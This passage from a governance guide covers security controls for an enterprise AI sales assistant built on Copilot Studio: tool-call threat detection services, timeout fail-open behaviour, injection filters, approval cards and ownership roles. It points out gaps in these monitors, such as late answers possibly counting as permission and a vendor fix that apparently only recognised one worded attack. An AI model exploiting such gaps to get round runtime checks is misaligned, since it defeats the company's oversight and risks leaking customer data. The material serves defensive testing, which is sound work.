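### Building the check behind a switch

Copilot Studio has a setting that lets an administrator connect a threat detection service, which approves or blocks each tool call. Companies can use Microsoft Defender, buy another vendor's service or do the engineering to write their own. Microsoft (2026) argues that companies need such checks because they have to verify what an agent does while it runs as well as how it was built.

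If Dana's company wrote such a service, it would be the policy decision point for `send_email`. For each proposed call, Copilot Studio sends the service the arguments, Dana's user ID, recent messages and earlier tool results. If the service blocks the call, the assistant stops and tells Dana.

An administrator can connect the service using a few screens and a short script. Checking the recipient against the customer database needs engineering, because only the company can write that lookup.

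The service has one second to answer. By default, the agent goes ahead if the service fails, though an administrator can choose to block instead. It isn't clear whether that choice covers late answers. Microsoft's guide for developers says that a late answer counts as permission, while Pangea's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collectors*, the manual for a CrowdStrike product, says that the administrator's choice applies. The company should test this by making its own service answer slowly, because if late answers count as permission, an overloaded service would let every email through.

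Services also differ in what they examine. Copilot Studio sends the whole context, but CrowdStrike's product analyses only the tool's name and arguments, so it could stop an email to a forbidden address but couldn't tell that a figure in the text came from a competitor's record. Microsoft runs the check only for agents in which the model chooses the tools, not for older agents that follow a fixed script.

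Even the ready-made option requires two administrators to coordinate. According to Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*, one works in the Defender portal and the other in the Power Platform console, and both must enter the same application ID. If nobody has connected Microsoft 365 to Defender, the service still blocks suspicious calls, but the security team gets no alerts about them.

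The best argument against a sharp line between settings and engineering is that administrators can set detailed rules through a form once developers have built the checks behind it. AgentGuard lets administrators write rules about a tool's arguments this way. At Dana's company, an administrator could select `send_email`, then "recipient", then "must be a contact in the user's region". The last option would appear only after a developer had connected the customer database. The administrator could then tighten the rule for a new product launch without more code.

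This seems the right way for a large company to work, because one integration can then serve many agents. But a form doesn't prevent mistakes, such as selecting "any address in our records" instead of "contacts in the user's region".

### The controls one by one

The table applies to Dana's assistant on a platform like Copilot Studio. The tests in the last column should be run in a copy of the deployment with invented customers.

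| Control | What a console can set | What someone must build or connect | How to verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Require it for every agent | Accounts for any users outside the company | Open the agent's link without logging in |
| Credentials | Forbid builders' own credentials | A narrow identity for agents that run without a user | Sign in as Dana and ask for South's accounts |
| Sharing | Cap the number of users, forbid groups | A process for removing people who already have access | Compare the list of users with the sales team |
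| Connectors | Block a connector | Narrow tools for risky changes | Try to publish an agent that uses a blocked connector |
| Ways out | List permitted addresses for web requests | A chat window that loads no outside images, and a proxy for name lookups | Plant marker data and watch the test domain's logs |
| Injection filter | Turn on the platform's detector | A test set drawn from the company's own leads | Count missed attacks and false alarms |
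| Tool-call check | Connect a service, block calls if it fails | The service and its rules | Take the service offline, then make it answer slowly |
| Human approval | Require it for chosen tools, where the platform offers this | A card with the exact recipients and text, tied to one call | Change the recipient after approval |
| Access to records | Choose whose credentials the tool uses | Rules for rows and fields in the database | Replace the model with a script that requests forbidden records |
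| Data labels | Display existing document labels | Labels for each field, and a check before sending | Try to email one customer's deal size to another |
| Audit log | Choose how long to keep the text of conversations | Trace numbers across systems, and a copy that administrators can't edit | Follow one request through every log |

### Who should own each part

Omar built the assistant, so he should justify each tool, write the instructions and remove whatever the sales team no longer uses. He shouldn't also approve its exceptions to company policy. If he leaves, someone has to take over the assistant or shut it down. Otherwise, it will fall into the tenth group on Microsoft's list.

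Microsoft's *Implement a zoned governance strategy* also recommends choosing who builds an agent according to its risk. It lets approved employees build agents for other departments under IT review, and reserves the most critical agents for professional developers. Dana's assistant reads customer accounts and writes to people outside the company, so professional developers should take it over even if Omar's first version works well.

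The platform administrator sets the defaults, data policies and sharing limits, and keeps an inventory of every agent. The security team writes the rules for the tool-call check, tests the deployment by attacking it, and receives the alarms. The team must also be able to disable an agent without asking its builder.

These people may not control the customer database. The engineers who run it have to write the rules that keep Dana out of South, and the company should name one of them as responsible for those rules. Otherwise the platform administrator may assume that the database restricts access to records, while the database team assumes that the agent does.

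The vendor is responsible for the parts of an agent platform that customers can't access. In Copilot Studio, according to the security company Pluto Security, Microsoft manages the software that runs the agents, and the customer manages the configuration. Customers can't easily check Microsoft's part. Researchers describe on the Cloud Security Alliance's website how they reported a critical leak in an agent built with Copilot Studio. Microsoft fixed it within two months without giving details, and the researchers' tests suggested that the fix was mainly a classifier that recognised their attack text, so a differently worded attack might still work. Dana's company should therefore ask its vendor to disclose what each security fix changed, and rerun its own test attacks after each one.
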